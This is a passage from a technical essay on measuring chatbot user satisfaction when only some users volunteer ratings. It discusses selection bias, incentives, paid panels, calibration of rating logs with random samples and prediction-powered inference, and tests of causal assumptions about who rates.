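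The people who answered only because of larger incentives differed from the non-participants even more than the other participants did, so the bias grew as participation rose. Reminders changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing non-participants who saw the invitation and declined from those who never saw it. J-PAL, a research centre, had advised researchers that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving that subsample more weight would reduce bias. It changed that advice because of this study.

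A partial follow-up of chatbot users could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 70% of all users are satisfied, but only 40% answer at first, and 68% of those are satisfied. The follow-up reaches half of the remaining users, and 80% of those it reaches are satisfied. Using them to represent everyone who didn't answer at first gives an overall estimate of 75%, which is further from the truth than the original 68%.

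Payment might also change the answers. In Norway, 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched the official records, and accuracy barely varied with the incentive. But there is no official record of satisfaction to check ratings against, and paid users may rate more generously. According to *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015), researchers disagree about how payment affects the quality of survey answers. Most studies don't separate people who answer only because of the money from people who would have answered anyway, so their comparisons also have a selection problem.

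The operator could instead make rating compulsory, for example by blocking the next message until the user has rated the last answer. Then S is 1 for everyone who continues, so no other variable affects S among them. Some people will press whichever button is closest. If 20% press at random, a policy that satisfies 70% of users gets 66% approval, and a true difference of 3 points between policies shrinks to 2.4. Other users will leave instead of rating, which brings back selection bias if unhappy users are more likely to leave. Compulsory rating is also likely to annoy people more than an optional question would.

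### Paid panels and recorded traits

Members of a paid panel agree in advance to rate every answer. Selection then happens before treatment, as in the drug trial described by He and colleagues, so neither the response nor satisfaction with it can influence S, as long as panelists do rate every answer. The arrow from user traits to S remains because certain kinds of people join panels, and a randomised comparison that is valid for the panel may not hold for all users. For example, a new model might raise the share of satisfied users by 5 percentage points among novices and lower it by 5 points among experts. If 80% of users are novices, overall satisfaction rises by 3 points, but in a panel with equal numbers of novices and experts it doesn't change.

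People paid to chat may also invent questions and care less about a wrong answer than real users would. The operator could give panelists prompts from real conversations. In the causal graph that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use, assigning prompts at random removes the confounding that arises when people write their own. But a layperson would then rate answers to a medical expert's questions, and those ratings don't count toward V(π).

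The operator can avoid much of this problem by recruiting panelists from the app's own users and having them rate their ordinary conversations. It can then compare how those who joined and those who declined used the app before the invitation. If panelists quit after bad answers, the graph again has an arrow from satisfaction to S, so the operator has to track who leaves.

Recording more traits can let the averaging formula adjust for causes of rating that were previously unrecorded, though it doesn't remove their arrows from the graph. The operator should ask everyone about these traits at sign-up, before any model response can affect their answers. This makes the form longer and collects more personal data, and some users will skip optional questions. For returning users, the log already shows how often they have rated answers before, which is a promising variable to adjust for. Standard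 characteristics may not be enough, though. In the Norwegian study, adjusting for a rich set of them did little to reduce the differences between participants and non-participants.

### Calibrating a large log with a small random sample

A small random sample can make a large log of volunteered ratings more useful. For example, a log of a million conversations with 8,000 thumbs up and 16,000 thumbs down fits both World 1 and World 2. If a random sample of 2,000 users shows that 80% are satisfied, the operator is in World 1, where the rating-rate ratio κ is 8.

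The volunteered ratings don't improve the overall estimate of 80%, but they help with topics that have few conversations in the random sample. Suppose one topic has 10,000 conversations, with 90 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. The random sample would contain about 20 of these conversations, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. If κ is also 8 for this topic, the true odds are 90/80 × 8 = 9, so 90% of its users are satisfied, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

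The operator can check whether κ is similar across topics by estimating it separately for the largest topics, and should estimate it again for each new model. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend labelling a sample once to set the thresholds for quality alerts. If the operator drew that sample at random and had the users themselves label it, the labels could also replace Morandi and Viswanathan's weakly supported prior on κ.

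The other approach is prediction-powered inference, a version of the doubly robust estimator for ratings collected at random:

V ≈ (1/N) Σ m + (1/n) Σ (R − m).

The first sum covers all N conversations and the second covers the n randomly chosen ones. The predictions m can come from a reward model trained on the volunteered ratings, or from a language model acting as a judge. Random selection with known probabilities makes the estimate right on average even if m is badly biased. Kawano and colleagues and *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) both point out that this fails if the ratings in the second sum are volunteered, because m's errors on those conversations may not match its errors on the others.

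The gain in precision is often modest. From a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the variance when N is very large is about

(share of wrong predictions − squared bias of the predictions) / n.

Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, and m correctly identifies 85% of them and 75% of the dissatisfied users. The variance is then 0.179/n, compared with 0.21/n for the random ratings alone, which is equivalent to having 17% more random ratings. If m is right only 60% of the time for both groups, the variance is 0.374/n, so the operator would do better to ignore it. Multiplying m by a tuned factor, as in the ranking method described earlier, avoids most of this loss.

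Kawano and colleagues tested such methods on random samples from PRISM, with about 6,800 ratings spread over 63 groups of conversations. With the ratings alone, the typical error for a group was 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. Adding scores from a language model judge, which rated all 68,371 responses for about six dollars, reduced the error only to 2.4. Adding facts such as the response's length and whether the participant had chosen it reduced the error to 2.1. Smoothing, which pulls noisy group estimates toward a pattern shared by all the groups, reduced it to 1.5.

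These studies calibrate automatic scores. Applying their methods to a reward model trained on thumbs ratings is an extrapolation, but the formula doesn't depend on where the predictions come from. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample, using the scores to organise it, and adding further corrections only if they are worth their full cost.

### What a log can test

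The log can be used to refute some of the assumptions that a graph's missing arrows express. Under Mohan and Pearl's criterion for data with missing values, an independence is testable if the missingness indicators of all the incomplete variables involved are among the variables held fixed, or can be added to them without opening a path.

If satisfaction is the only variable with missing values in the log, the operator can test whether subscribers and free users who get the same answers rate equally often, because the log records every user's subscription status and whether they rated. It can also test whether approval depends on country among raters. If users are asked for ratings at random, those who respond should match everyone else on all recorded traits, apart from chance differences. If subscribers are clearly over-represented among those who respond, something influences who responds.

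No log lets us test whether satisfaction and rating are independent, as Worlds 1 and 2 illustrated. Whatever the log contains, we can assume that silent users are exactly as satisfied as raters within each group of conversations with the same prompt, response and recorded traits. This gives a complete population that fits the log perfectly and has no arrow from satisfaction to rating.

Mohan and Pearl warn of a related mistake, in which an analyst fills in the gaps by assuming that satisfaction and rating are independent, and then tests their independence in the completed data. The test will always pass because the analyst built the result into the data. Earlier work cited in *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) also found that existing indicators of bias were poor at detecting it when nonresponse depended on the missing answers.

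More assumptions can be tested when several variables have missing values. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) extends Mohan and Pearl's criterion with an example that could describe a user who can rate two answers in a row. Whether the user rates the second answer may depend on whether and how they rated the first. The assumption to test is that whether the user rates the first answer is unrelated to their satisfaction with the second. With yes-or-no variables, this graph has seven free parameters and the log provides eight independent numbers, so the data can contradict the graph.

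Comparing only people who rated the second answer would be misleading, because the decision to rate it is a collider. Nabi and Bhattacharya weight each of these people by the inverse of their chance of rating the second answer, which removes the known influences on that decision. The test can detect some errors in the graph, but it has to assume there is no direct arrow from satisfaction with the second answer to whether the user rates it, because otherwise the weights would be wrong.

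### Probing how people rate

An operator can learn more by varying the chance that a given person answers, for example with random differences in payment, reminders or the prominence of the request. Asking twice as many users in the same way won't help, since the same kinds of people will answer. As with the nudges used as instruments earlier, a difference in reported satisfaction between the randomized groups is evidence of selection. Dutz and colleagues used this test in Norway and found substantial differences between incentive groups.

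The test needs many answers. With 1,000 from each of two groups and about 70% of respondents satisfied, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, so the test would miss a true gap of 3 points about 70% of the time. Dutz and colleagues re-analysed an earlier study that had found little sign of selection, and concluded that, for all but one of its variables, the study was too small to detect meaningful differences. Even with strong encouragement, most people may not respond. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), payment and two reminders raised the response rate among researchers from 1.9% to about 4.5%.

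Many surveys pay everyone the same amount, which makes this test impossible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. A chatbot operator could keep a small unpaid group throughout and compare its answers with those of the paid users.

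Late answers may also help estimate satisfaction among people who never answer. Suppose the app asks 5,000 users whether they are satisfied. A thousand answer at once, and 62% of them are satisfied. Another thousand answer after a reminder, and 78% are satisfied. If the remaining 3,000 resemble the late group, about 75% of all users are satisfied, compared with 70% of those who answered. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) develops a correction based on this kind of extrapolation.

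The Norwegian results show why this can fail. People who need a reminder may never have seen the first request, and they may have little in common with people who saw it and refused. A chatbot operator can analyse these two groups separately by recording whether the question appeared on the user's screen.

A third probe compares raters on something the policy can't affect, such as account age at the start of the test. Randomisation should give the two groups of users similar account ages, so if the raters in the two groups differ in account age, the response has changed who rates. In the earlier test of a plain and a warm response, novices gave 25% of the ratings for the plain response and 75% for the warm one. Suppose 20% of novices and 80% of experts have accounts more than a year old. Users with these older accounts would then make up 65% of raters for the plain response and 35% for the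 warm one. With 200 ratings each, this 30-point gap is about six times its standard error, so the operator would know that the 25-point gain in approval was suspect, even without a record of who is an expert.

Passing this check doesn't prove that a comparison is sound, because the raters may differ in ways unrelated to account age. The check also can't detect selection that affects both groups of raters equally. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) recommends a similar placebo check for studies in which a language model labels conversations, to see whether the model's errors follow the pattern under study. An operator who infers satisfaction from users' messages could use the same kind of check.

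### If nobody knows the true graph

Any estimate of satisfaction that starts from ratings makes assumptions about who rates, so the objection that nobody knows the true graph of why people rate also applies to methods that don't use a graph. Reporting the raw approval rate assumes that silent users are as satisfied as raters. Weighting by topic assumes the same within each topic. As Mohan and Pearl note, all methods for missing data rely on assumptions about why the data are missing. Researchers often don't state theirs. Dutz and colleagues reviewed recent survey-based papers in five leading economics journals and found that nearly half didn't discuss nonresponse bias.

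However, the objection is a good reason not to rely on a single graph. A correction based on a plausible graph can make an estimate worse, and in the Norwegian survey some widely used reweighting methods increased the bias. An operator can draw several plausible graphs, use the probes to rule some out, and see which conclusions hold under the rest.

When the operator's software chooses at random which users to ask for ratings, the operator knows that satisfaction didn't influence who was asked. This leaves fewer arrows in the causal graph open to dispute. The operator still has to make assumptions about who answers, but the more people the follow-up reaches, the less those assumptions can change the result.
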